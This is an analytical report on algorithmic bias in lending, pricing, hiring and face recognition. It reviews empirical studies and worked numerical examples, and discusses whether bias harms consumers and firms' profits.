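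Some economists doubt that the interest rate is the right price to compare. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, for a lower rate. Suppose two people borrow $250,000, and one pays $2,500 up front to cut the rate by a quarter of a point, which saves $625 in the first year. Their rates differ, but they may have had the same offer. If white borrowers buy points more often, some of the racial gap in rates comes from how people chose to pay. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* reports on a study of online lenders' own data that adjusted for fees and found no significant racial gap in loan terms. The headline overstates this result, because failing to find a gap doesn't prove there is none, but the study does suggest that fees matter.

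The evidence on refusals is weaker. In 2019 Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, and that online lenders did not discriminate in approvals. The abstract of the 2022 article gives no count of rejections. To make such an estimate reliably, a researcher needs to see everything the lender saw. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with strong credit files and 60% of those with weak ones, whatever their race. If 70% of white applicants and 50% of minority applicants have strong files, it approves 81% of the first group and 75% of the second. A researcher who cannot see the files would find a gap of six points and wrongly attribute 60,000 rejections per million minority applications to discrimination. The guarantee does not solve this problem, because lenders can reject applications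 for reasons that are missing from the researcher's data.

### When a better model sorts borrowers differently

Bartlett and colleagues held risk constant and looked for a markup. A lender can also change what people pay by changing its estimate of their risk. To study this, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional statistical models and machine learning in *Predictably Unequal?*. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

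This can happen even if the new model is more accurate for everyone. Suppose two groups have 100 borrowers each, 10% of each group will default, and the old model gives everyone a risk of 10%. The new model gives 60 people in the first group a risk of 6% and the other 40 a risk of 16%. In the second group, it gives 40 people a risk of 4% and the other 60 a risk of 14%. The average is still 10% in both groups. But if the lender prices by risk, most of the first group now pays less and most of the second group pays more.

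Suppose the lender lends only to people with a risk below 9%. It would have refused all 200 borrowers under the old model, but under the new one it can approve 60 in the first group and 40 in the second. Both groups are better off, although the first gains more. Fuster and colleagues found a similar split when they put their predictions into a simple model of a competitive credit market. Machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between and within racial groups, but it helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages, according to their summary on VoxEU.

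They also asked how machine learning produced the unequal effects. The model might have used other variables as proxies for race, or it might have picked up finer patterns in the permitted data, such as a late payment mattering more for people with high debts. Most of the effect came from the finer patterns, so a lender that searched only for proxies would miss most of it.

Fuster and colleagues derived these results from historical loans and a model of how lenders compete. They did not observe a lender switching systems. The switch could also harm some minority borrowers and help others. Someone who already had a mortgage offer might now get a worse rate, while someone the old model would have rejected might get a loan for the first time.

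### Airbnb's pricing tool

Algorithmic bias can harm a firm's suppliers as well as its customers. Airbnb hosts, for example, can let the company's Smart Pricing tool set their nightly rates. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) used the tool's introduction as a natural experiment in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* They followed just over 9,000 properties in seven large US cities and used a deep-learning model to infer each host's race from the profile photo.

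Among hosts who adopted the tool, the average nightly rate fell by 5.7% but daily revenue rose by 8.6%, which implies about 15% more bookings. Before the tool existed, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. The Rotman School of Management, where Mehta works, reports that Black hosts gained $13.92 a night from adopting the tool and white hosts gained $5.22. The difference of $8.70 is about 71% of the old gap.

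The tool narrowed the racial revenue gap among the Airbnb hosts who used it, but Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt it. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* reports that the gap across all hosts grew after the tool arrived.

Lower adoption of the tool among Black hosts, the usual explanation for why the gap grew, does not fit the published figures by itself. If 50% of white hosts adopted it, a rate 41% lower would mean that 29.5% of Black hosts did. The average gain across adopters and non-adopters would then be $2.61 for white hosts and $4.11 for Black hosts, which would narrow the gap by $1.50. Something else must have widened it. Hosts who kept their old prices may have lost bookings to neighbours who cut theirs, and a larger share of Black hosts kept their old prices. The estimated gains may also be unreliable, because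 hosts chose whether to adopt.

Zhang suggests that Black hosts gained more from the tool because they face different demand from guests. If so, a tool that ignores race may set the wrong price for both groups. US law bars developers from building race into such an algorithm, though they could use socio-economic data that is correlated with race. Nobody knows why fewer Black hosts switched the tool on. Airbnb told Tech Brew (2021) that active US listings using the tool had risen by more than 50% over three years, and that it planned to examine the tool's use by perceived race.

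### Separating price differences from bias

Personalised prices are unequal by design, so a reviewer has to work out which differences are bias against a group. An online shop might charge half its customers $90 for an item and the other half $110. The item costs the shop the same either way, so the customers who pay $110 have a reason to complain. But if the same share of every group pays $110, the shop is not treating any group worse than another.

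Harm is harder to work out in insurance because some customers cost more to serve than others. Suppose a car insurer charges everyone $600, then begins to estimate each driver's risk. Low-risk drivers now pay $500 and high-risk drivers pay $700, and both premiums match their expected claims. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B are low-risk, group A pays $580 on average and group B pays $620. Group B now pays $20 more per driver than under the flat premium, but only because group A had been paying part of group B's claims.

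The insurer then adds $30 to the bills of customers who rarely compare quotes, who make up 20% of group A and 50% of group B. This raises the average bill by $6 in group A and $15 in group B, so the gap grows from $40 to $49. The extra $9 is unrelated to claims and is the same kind of harm as the mortgage markup, while the original $40 reflects real differences in cost.

A researcher outside the insurer would see only the $49, not the expected claims. Bartlett and colleagues could work out more because the guarantee on a mortgage fixes the cost of its risk.

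### Whether AI interviews lead to better hires

Hiring has the best evidence on what happens when software replaces part of a human process, because researchers have run randomized experiments with real applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

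Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a difference of about 103 offers per 10,000 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and still hold it a month later, although the recruiters had expected the AI group to do worse.

Lenient grading does not seem to explain the extra offers in the AI group. Recruiters did give the AI interviews higher scores, mostly by moving people from low scores to medium ones, and they may have been more generous because nobody on the staff had conducted those interviews, whereas in the human group they graded their own. But if they had merely lowered their standards, the extra hires should have done worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be working a month later, and *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the latest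 version of the paper, reports no decline in productivity. The extra offers also do not seem to have come at other applicants' expense, since recruiters judged each person against a fixed standard.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested a different use of AI interviews, for junior technical jobs. All the applicants in the first experiment completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report on it. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen reports then interviewed the finalists. Among finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from résumés alone. The experiment had only 140 finalists, so the true improvement could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

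A second experiment with 70 finalists found an improvement of 20 points, but chance could explain it. Aka and colleagues did not observe how well anyone did the job. Two of the four researchers also list the vendor, micro1, as an affiliation.

### Whom recruiters and algorithms shortlist

People made the final choice in both of those experiments. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judgements of the same interviews. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. Four professional recruiters scored the recordings, and a widely used commercial tool scored the transcripts.

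Men were 59% of the people interviewed, 62.9% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48.1% of the tool's. Black, Hispanic and other under-represented minority applicants were 32% of the pool, 30.3% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37.4% of the tool's. A firm that replaced these recruiters with this tool would shortlist more women and more minority applicants.

Someone auditing the tool alone, against a standard of equal selection rates, could conclude that it has an adverse impact on men. If the tool chose a shortlist of 255 people, it would include about 20% of the men and 32% of the women. The impact ratio for men would be 0.64, well below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, with z about 4. The recruiters' list passes the rule, with a ratio of about 0.85 for women, but compared with that list the tool appears to remove a bias against women.

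Knowing which list was more accurate would help to decide between these readings. Avery and colleagues looked the applicants up on LinkedIn a year later. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role. The same difference in recruiters' scores corresponded to 3.9 points, or 0.9 points when the analysis included both scores. The AI score also predicted success about equally well for men and women. But it explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and finding one depends on other employers, who may also be biased. These results also do not establish that a man and a woman with the same score were equally good candidates.

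Another tool had the opposite effect on women. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of CVs and contact people who might suit a job. When they searched without looking at the AI's recommendations, they contacted women at 0.81 times the rate for men. If they had contacted the AI's top recommendations instead, the ratio would have been 0.70. When they looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people, it was 0.85.

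Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI was trained on data from when recruiters could still see names and photos. They conclude that people and AI together are fairer than either alone, but recruiters chose for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, so the vacancies where they looked may have differed from those where they did not. The ratios also cover everyone in the database, including people who did not suit the job, and Jobindex does not know who was hired.

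### Applicants who give up

A shortlist leaves out people who withdrew before anyone scored them. Avery and colleagues asked one group of applicants only to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, and of those asked to record answers alone, 40% finished. Women and men were equally likely to continue when there was no interview, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded one. Even among applicants whose CV scores were in the top quarter, 89% continued when there was no interview and 40% completed a recorded one.

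Most of this loss came from the recording format. Telling people an AI would grade them lowered completion by about three points, which could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 606 people with suitable skills imagined getting one of the two invitations. Those who imagined being asked to record themselves thought the employer had invited more applicants, and rated the process as less fair. The recorded interviews put some women off, but the AI scoring favoured women in this study, so an employer could replace the interviews and keep the scoring.

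The interview that Aka and colleagues studied took 30 to 40 minutes. In the second experiment, about 75% of the applicants the vendor invited never finished it, and the share was slightly higher among women than men. The interview saved recruiters about 78 hours of work but took applicants about 4,170 hours, or 53 hours for each hour saved.

When Jabarian and Henkel offered applicants a choice of interviewer, 78% picked the AI. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported discrimination based on sex, against 5.98% in the human group. These figures measure how applicants felt they were treated, not gaps in job offers. But 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical problems.

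### Rite Aid's face recognition

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, according to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC says Rite Aid and two contractors built a database of tens of thousands of images of people whom the company suspected of crimes. Many were low-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system alerted staff when it matched a shopper to one of these images.

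The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches. Some linked a shopper to a person whose suspected offence had happened thousands of miles away. Employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, sometimes in front of friends or family. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system, and it discouraged employees from revealing it. The FTC also said the company never checked the system's accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterwards.

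A small error rate can do a lot of damage. If a system wrongly flags one shopper in 1,000, and 200 stores each have 2,000 visitors a day, staff get a total of 400 false alerts every day, and each time it looks to them as if a known thief has walked in.

The FTC said that false matches by Rite Aid's system were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. This compares stores, so it does not show how often the system misidentified individual Black, Asian and white shoppers. The FTC's announcement also gives no error rate for either group of stores. Security guards working without cameras wrongly suspect people too, so finding out whether the system made things worse for Black and Asian shoppers would require a count of false accusations in similar stores that did not have it. The FTC's case did not depend on that comparison,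 because the charge was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

The settlement, which the FTC announced in December 2023, bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It must delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and tell others who received them to do the same. If it later uses another biometric security system, it must notify people when it adds them to the database and when it acts against them because of an alert. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*, Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores.

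### Which harms have a price

The mortgage and Airbnb studies can report their results in dollars because they measure higher prices and lower incomes. The cost of a refusal depends on what the person does next. Someone who is refused a $250,000 mortgage and finds another at half a percentage point more pays about $1,250 extra in the first year. Someone who cannot buy a home may lose far more, or may avoid a debt they could not have repaid. Converting the estimate of up to 1.3 million rejected applications into dollars would therefore require knowing what the applicants did afterward.

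Lost opportunities in hiring are also hard to price. Multiplying Black applicants' shortfall in recommendations at pymetrics by a salary would greatly exaggerate the loss, because a recommendation is not a job offer. Worse service may have no obvious price either. In the hospital case, Obermeyer and colleagues measured it by how ill people were.

Wrongful suspicion is the hardest harm to put a dollar amount on. The FTC's announcement includes no payment to Rite Aid's customers, and being searched in front of one's family causes no direct financial loss.

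Applicants' time is easier to value, though firms rarely count it. Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview saved the recruiters about $4,300 in labour. At $20 an hour, the time applicants spent on it was worth about $83,000.

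## Judging whether bias costs the firm money

A firm can harm its customers and applicants without losing anything. An employer does not pay for the hours people spend on its interviews, and a lender that overcharges some borrowers keeps the money. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether bias also lowers profits.

One view is that a biased firm earns less than it could because it turns away good customers and workers. Gary Becker argued in 1957 that competition would hurt employers who dislike a group, because rivals without that dislike could hire its members and have lower labour costs. In the 1970s, economists developed the opposing theory of statistical discrimination, in which a firm with poor information about individuals can earn more by taking group averages into account.

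### How judging people by their group can pay

Suppose a lender wants to predict each applicant's quality, meaning how profitable that person would be as a customer. It cannot observe quality. It sees only a score, which equals the person's quality plus a random error. Ukanwa and Rust (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias in Service*, use a standard formula for the prediction:

predicted quality = γ × score + (1 − γ) × group average

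The weight γ (gamma) is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from real differences in quality:

γ = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of the error)

If the scores contain no error, γ is 1 and the group average doesn't affect the prediction. As the error grows, γ falls towards 0 and the prediction moves towards the group average, because a score far above that average is more likely to be partly due to luck.

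Two applicants each score 70. The first comes from a group with an average quality of 50, and the second from a group with an average of 65. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted quality of at least 65.

| | First applicant (group average 50) | Second applicant (group average 65) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.6 | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62, refused | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 65 = 68, accepted |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68, accepted | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 65 = 69.5, accepted |

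When γ is 0.6, someone from the first group needs a score of 75 to get a loan, while someone from the second group needs only 65. When γ is 0.9, the first group needs about 67. Ukanwa and Rust measure bias as the difference between the predictions for two people with the same score. In this example, raising γ from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces that difference from 6 points to 1.5.

The lender does turn away good customers. Suppose quality and the error both follow bell curves, with variances of 150 and 100, so γ is 0.6. Among people from the first group who score 70, about 35% have a true quality above 65. But their average quality is 62, so lending to all of them would lose money. The lender cannot tell which 35% to accept, so it does better by refusing them all.

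This result depends on the lender having the right average. If the first group's true average is 60 but the lender believes it is 50, the correct prediction for someone who scores 70 is 66, and the lender loses money on each refusal. The calculation also leaves out the law, which may forbid the lender from considering the group at all.

### When word of mouth reverses the advantage

The formula assumes a fixed pool of applicants. Ukanwa and Rust studied what happens when people choose where to apply based on their friends' experiences. They used an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many customers and firms each follow simple rules. Their experiments were runs of this model and involved no real customers.

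The main version has two lenders and 787 customers, whose friendships copy the Facebook links between first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark. The women, who were 22% of the students, represent a group with an average quality of 640, and everyone else has an average of 723. These figures come from the average US credit scores of Black and white consumers. Customers with a quality above 620 are profitable.

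One lender is "group-aware" and uses each group's average in the formula, while the other is "group-blind" and uses a single average for everyone. Every month for five simulated years, some customers look for a loan. They ask their friends which lenders have given them loans, and they favour the lender that has served more of their friends and is closer to home.

| Average over 5,760 runs | Group-aware lender | Group-blind lender |
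|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepted, lower-average group | 68.8% | 87.0% |
| Applicants accepted, higher-average group | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| Applications over five years | 471 | 503 |
| Total profit | 41,365 | 43,230 |

The group-aware lender earned more at first, as the theory of statistical discrimination predicts. The group-blind lender overtook it after five months on average and finished with 4.5% more profit.

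The group-blind lender earned more because it received more applications, not because it chose its customers better. Its profit per application was about 86, compared with about 88 for the group-aware lender. About five sixths of its extra profit came from the higher-average group. It accepted slightly fewer of their applications than its rival did, but it had served more people overall, and members of that group heard about this from their friends.

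This outcome depends on several assumptions. One is that the lender has a competitor that uses a different type of algorithm. When both simulated lenders used the same type, word of mouth made no difference, and a lender with no competitor earned more by being group-aware. Another is that customers in each group are influenced by friends in the other. The more weight customers gave to friends from their own group, the better the group-aware lender did, because members of the more profitable group then stayed with it.

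Customers judge a lender by the share of their friends it has served, so a friend who never applied counts the same as one it refused. This favors the lender with more customers, regardless of why it has them, and an early lead tends to grow.

In the simulation, both groups are also profitable on average. If one group's average were below the cut-off, as in the example with averages of 50 and 65, word of mouth could bring the group-blind lender many customers who lose it money. The simulation sets profit equal to quality minus 620, so a customer 30 points below the cut-off costs as much as one 30 points above it earns. In real lending, one default can wipe out the profit from several good loans, so accepting people near the cut-off is more expensive than in the simulation.

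The group-blind lender's advantage is unreliable even within the simulation. Its profit was 1,865 higher on average, but Ukanwa and Rust's regression results imply that the difference varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 16,600. If the differences follow a bell curve, the group-blind lender earned more in only about 54% of runs. How close each lender happened to be to its customers had a large effect on the result.

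The simulation shows that statistical discrimination can stop being profitable once customers talk to each other, but it does not estimate how often this happens to real firms. Ukanwa and Rust write that TikTok would lose more than 70 million visitors a month at the rate of customer loss they observed. To get this figure, they apply a result about simulated lenders to a video platform.

*Algorithmic Discrimination in Service* (Ukanwa and Rust, 2020), an earlier version of the study, uses the Apple Card as its real example. In 2019, the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they shared their finances. The posts spread widely, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation. This is evidence that complaints can spread, but the study's simulated customers only notice who got a loan, and never complain about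 bias or even know about it.

The 2020 version also has advice for firms that keep using group information. They can measure individuals more accurately, which raises γ, and they can gain more experience with different populations. Both should reduce the bias and improve long-term profits.

### A microlender that favoured women

Statistical discrimination is profitable only if a firm's beliefs about groups are accurate and its staff care only about profit. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a lender where neither was true. Employees at the lender, an online platform in Asia, decided who got loans of about $450 for one to eight months, and they favoured women.

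Hu and colleagues distinguished two reasons for this. An employee with a preference-based bias would rather lend to a woman even when a man would be just as profitable. An employee with a belief-based bias expects men to be worse borrowers than women with the same characteristics. Both biases make a man less likely to get a loan, so a single decision can't show which one the employee has. Repeat borrowing helps distinguish them. Once a man has repaid several loans, the employee's beliefs about men in general should matter less, while a preference for women would persist.

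The researchers modeled how an employee decides on an application. The employee estimates the chance of repayment from the applicant's characteristics and past loans, works out the expected profit, and subtracts a penalty if the applicant is a man. They then estimated the penalty and starting beliefs that best matched the decisions on 311,200 applications from 2015 to 2017. They found both biases, but the belief-based one faded as employees saw how each person repaid.

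To find out what the biases cost, the researchers needed to know whether the applicants the employees refused would have repaid. They had repayment records for every applicant from one month, when the platform approved everyone as an experiment. They applied their model of the employees to these applicants, then set the penalty, the difference in beliefs, or both to zero. Hu, Huang and colleagues' *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, a 2021 version of the study, gives the amounts. The gap in the table is the approval rate for good borrowers who are women minus the rate for those who are men, in percentage points.

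| | Employees: profit | Employees: gap | Algorithm: profit | Algorithm: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both biases present | 151,047 | 9.7 | 167,260 | 7.5 |
| Preference removed | 155,037 (+2.6%) | 6.9 | 172,126 (+2.9%) | 6.2 |
| Belief removed | 156,958 (+3.9%) | 5.1 | 171,352 (+2.4%) | 7.4 |
| Both removed | 160,190 (+6.1%) | 2.5 | 174,535 (+4.3%) | 5.6 |

Women at this lender repaid somewhat better than men, so the employees' belief had a basis. But profit rose when the simulated employees stopped considering sex, which suggests that the employees had overestimated the difference. A firm can therefore lose money when its employees act on a real difference between groups but overestimate its size.

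The right half of the table shows the results of training XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees, on the loans that the employees had approved. The resulting model earned 10.7% more than the employees and had a smaller gap between women and men. Its target variable was repayment, so it was not trained to reproduce the employees' preference for women, as a hiring model trained on recruiters' choices would be. The employees' bias affected only which loans were in the training data. Removing both biases from that data raised profit by a further 4.3%.

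Replacing the biased employees with the algorithm was more profitable for the lender than removing their bias. The algorithm, which was trained on biased data, earned about 16,200 more than the biased employees, while unbiased employees would have earned about 9,100 more. But the algorithm was less fair than unbiased employees, with a gap of 7.5 points, three times theirs.

*Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (Fu, Huang and Singh, 2020) examines a similar replacement at Prosper, an American website where many investors fund each loan. The paper's algorithm predicted defaults better than the investors did, but Ukanwa and Rust report that it also produced results biased by race and sex. A biased algorithm can therefore still earn more than the people it replaces.

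The size of the effect at the microlender is uncertain. *Uncovering the Source of Evaluation Bias in Micro-Lending* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), another early version based on the same data, estimated that removing the preference would raise profit by 0.18%, removing the belief by 1.83%, and removing both by 1.96%. Both biases reduce the lender's profit in each version, but the estimated total is either about 2% or about 6%, depending on the version. One likely reason is that the versions remove bias in different ways. In the version with the smaller gains, the simulated employees treat women as strictly as men, and the lender profits by refusing women who would default. In the version with the larger gains, they treat men as generously as women. The 2026 article attributes the extra profit mainly to approving more men who repay.

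Hu and colleagues suggest that a lender should use employees with less bias for new applicants and an algorithm for repeat borrowers. The gaps between women and men support this advice more than the profits do. Among new applicants, the gap was 2.0 points for simulated employees without bias and 4.0 points for an algorithm trained on their decisions. The researchers removed the simulated employees' bias by setting two numbers to zero. A real lender would have to find training that reduces bias, and the platform had never tried any.

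A lender can also lose money on the people its bias favours. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) showed 720 loan officers in Egypt past applications for small-business loans, with the applicants' names randomly changed. Officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name. The difference was mostly in poor applications, such as those for loans that had later defaulted. The officers were more likely to accept bad male customers than to turn away good female ones, so a review of lost customers alone would have missed most of the cost.

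### Giving unfamiliar candidates a chance

The lender that refused everyone in the south of a city never discovered its mistake, because it never lent to anyone there. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested whether an employer would gain from an algorithm that picks some candidates because it has little data on people like them.

They used applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, where the decision was whom to interview. They built two algorithms. The conventional one ranks candidates by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring one adds a bonus for uncertainty in that estimate, using a technique called an upper confidence bound.

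Suppose the firm has interviewed 400 people similar to candidate A and hired 80, or 20%. It has interviewed only 20 people similar to candidate B and hired three, or 15%. A conventional algorithm picks A. The standard error is 2 percentage points for A's estimate and 8 for B's. If the exploring algorithm adds a bonus of one standard error to each estimate, A gets 22% and B gets 23%, so it picks B. If the firm then interviews 100 more people like B and hires ten, the estimate falls to 11% and the bonus to 3 points, and the algorithm goes back to people like A. If the firm hires 30 instead, it has found a good source of candidates that the conventional algorithm would have ignored.

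| | Firm's recruiters | Conventional algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both algorithms also selected a larger share of women than the recruiters did. Compared with the recruiters, the exploring algorithm more than doubled both the hiring rate and the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic, so this firm did not have to choose between diversity and quality.

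However, the exploring algorithm would produce about 50 fewer hires per 1,000 interviews than the conventional one. The study is good evidence that the recruiters' choices were costing the firm money, because they used interviews on people it did not hire. It is weaker evidence that the conventional algorithm's narrow selection would cost it money. Exploring should benefit the firm later, when it uses what it has learned. In a simulation by Li and colleagues where the quality of applicants changed over time, exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively.

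The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes by giving more weight to interviewed people who resembled those the firm had passed over. If the firm interviewed one in ten candidates of a certain type, each one interviewed counted as ten. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had chosen people for good reasons that the data don't show, but the recruiters had seen little beyond the résumé information in the data and had not met the candidates.

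A separate check relied on the firm assigning applications at random to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. The people chosen by strict screeners did no better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones, although they should have if the recruiters had been spotting hidden talent. Among candidates whose chance of an interview depended on which screener they got, those the exploring algorithm rated highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

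"Hired" here means that the firm made an offer and the candidate accepted it. This measures the interviewers' judgement, which could itself be biased, not how much the person later earned for the firm. Li and colleagues had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small number of hires. The algorithms' scores matched these outcomes better than the scores from a model that imitated the recruiters, but the sample is too small and selective to establish much. The firm also never used either algorithm, so the researchers could not measure a change in revenue.

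An employer could try this approach without using race or sex. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the inputs, the algorithms still selected more Black, Hispanic and female candidates than the recruiters had. The exploring algorithm also chose better candidates than a conventional one with a quota for each group.

### Surveys of lost revenue

Articles about AI bias often say that it has already cost many firms revenue. One source for this claim is a survey DataRobot (2022) conducted with the World Economic Forum. DataRobot, which sells AI software and advice on avoiding bias, questioned more than 350 technology managers, data scientists and development leaders in the United States and Britain in 2021. Their organisations all used AI or planned to.

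Of the respondents, 36% said their organisation had experienced "challenges or direct business impact" from bias in its algorithms. The press release lists lost revenue (62%), lost customers (61%), lost employees (43%), legal fees (35%) and brand damage or media backlash (6%). As CIO Dive reported, the figures for revenue and customers refer only to the 36%, so about 22% of all respondents, or roughly 80 people, reported lost revenue. The headline, which says one in three organisations faced "direct business impact", leaves out the word "challenges".

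The survey gives no amounts, so a firm that lost $500 would count the same as one that lost $5 million. It also doesn't compare these firms' revenue with what they would have earned from an unbiased system, which a respondent would find hard to know. Customers whom a firm wrongly refuses do not appear in its accounts, and customers who leave rarely say that an algorithm was the reason. Technology staff also don't usually measure a firm's revenue.

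The answers also depend on whether a firm looked for bias. DataRobot reports that 77% of organisations had a test for bias in place before they discovered any. A firm that tests its systems is more likely to find a problem and report a loss than one that never checks, even if the second firm's systems are worse.

DataRobot had a commercial interest in the result. Its earlier survey (DataRobot, 2019) questioned people involved in buying AI and machine learning, who were potential customers. The surveys are still reasonable evidence of what technology managers worry about, but the answers would be much the same if bias had cost these firms very little. Hu and colleagues could quantify the loss at one lender only because the lender had approved every applicant for a month.

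### Which argument applies to a particular firm

Statistical discrimination is most likely to be profitable when individual scores are noisy, the firm's group averages are accurate, and the people it refuses have little influence on who applies next. A lender with no close rival, or one whose rivals all use the same rule, comes closest to meeting these conditions. Even then, any legal costs would reduce the profit.

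A firm is most likely to lose money from bias when its decisions differ from the best prediction it could have made. This can happen because its staff prefer one group, because they hold exaggerated beliefs, or because nobody has collected information that would separate good applicants from bad. In each case, reducing bias can also raise profit. The two goals are more likely to conflict once the firm already predicts as well as it can, which is when a fairness constraint starts to cost it money.

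Ignoring group membership doesn't always help. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour* describes research in which a lending model without data on gender unfairly turned down women. If women repay more often than men with the same credit record, such a model underestimates how likely women are to repay and overestimates how likely men are. The lender then loses good customers and takes on worse ones.

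A lender can test whether its cut-off is costing it money by making trial loans to applicants just below it, the same kind of loans that could have corrected the mistake in the south. Suppose it earns $50 on each repaid loan and loses $450 on each default, so it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. It approves 100 people from one group whom its model would narrowly have refused. If eight default, it earns 92 × $50 − 8 × $450 = $1,000, so the cut-off has been costing it $10 for each such refusal. If 15 default, it loses $2,500, so the refusals were saving it money. Repeating the test for another group shows whether the cut-off is too strict for one and too generous for the other.

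A sample of 100 loans is too small to distinguish 8% from 10%, because the standard error is about 3 percentage points. About 900 loans in each group would reduce it to one point. The test misses people who never apply because the lender refused their friends, so a lender with close competitors should also track how many applications it receives from each group.

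## How customers and investors react to biased algorithms

A biased system that makes profitable decisions can still cost a firm money if customers leave or investors sell their shares when they learn of the bias. In most studies of customers, researchers ask people what they think of invented companies. Studies of investors use real share prices, but few cases of bias are available to study.

### Do people blame algorithms less?

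Bigman and colleagues found that people feel less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) similarly found that consumers reacted more mildly to a brand's harmful error when an algorithm had made it than when a person had. Exceptions included algorithms that seemed humanlike. On this evidence, a firm that automates its decisions gets some protection from blame.

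Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026) seems to contradict this. They predicted that members of a protected group would turn against a firm whose algorithm discriminated against their group, because they would think the algorithm sorted people by stereotype, as a prejudiced person might. They report that a study of complaints and four experiments supported this prediction.

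These findings can all be true, because Bigman and colleagues compared algorithms with people, while Sarial-Abi and Giannetti compared algorithms that harm a group with algorithms that favour it. Suppose women rate an employer at 2 out of 7 when its recruiters discriminate against women, 2.5 when its algorithm does, and 3.5 when its algorithm favours women. They blame the algorithm less than the recruiters, but still rate the employer lower than when its algorithm favours them. The 2026 experiments included no human decision-maker, so they cannot show whether automation reduces blame.

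### Complaints from older customers

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's first study used complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US consumer finance regulator. They started with 621,219 written complaints from 2018 to 2021 and kept those with words such as "algorithm", "software", "computer" or "automatic". The regulator had marked 2,244 of these as coming from older people. Within that group, 264 complaints also contained a word that the researchers took as a sign of discrimination, such as "bias", "prejudice" or any word that includes "fair".

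Complaints with these words had a more negative tone, measured as the percentage of words that software counts as negative. The measure averaged 1.04% and was 0.20 percentage points higher for these complaints, or about one extra negative word in 500. If the software counts "unfair" as negative, using it once in a 500-word complaint would account for the whole difference.

The keywords are also a poor measure of discrimination by an algorithm. A customer who cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act over a failed automatic payment would count as alleging it. To detect stereotyping, the researchers searched for words linked to stereotypes of older people, including "senile" and "isolated" but also "grandparent" and "vacation". At least one of these words appeared in 444 complaints, more often in those that also contained discrimination words. But a customer who writes that a bank froze their card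 on vacation would match the search without accusing the bank's software of stereotyping them. The study shows that certain words tend to appear together in complaints, which is weak evidence about how older people react to bias.

### Experiments with invented companies

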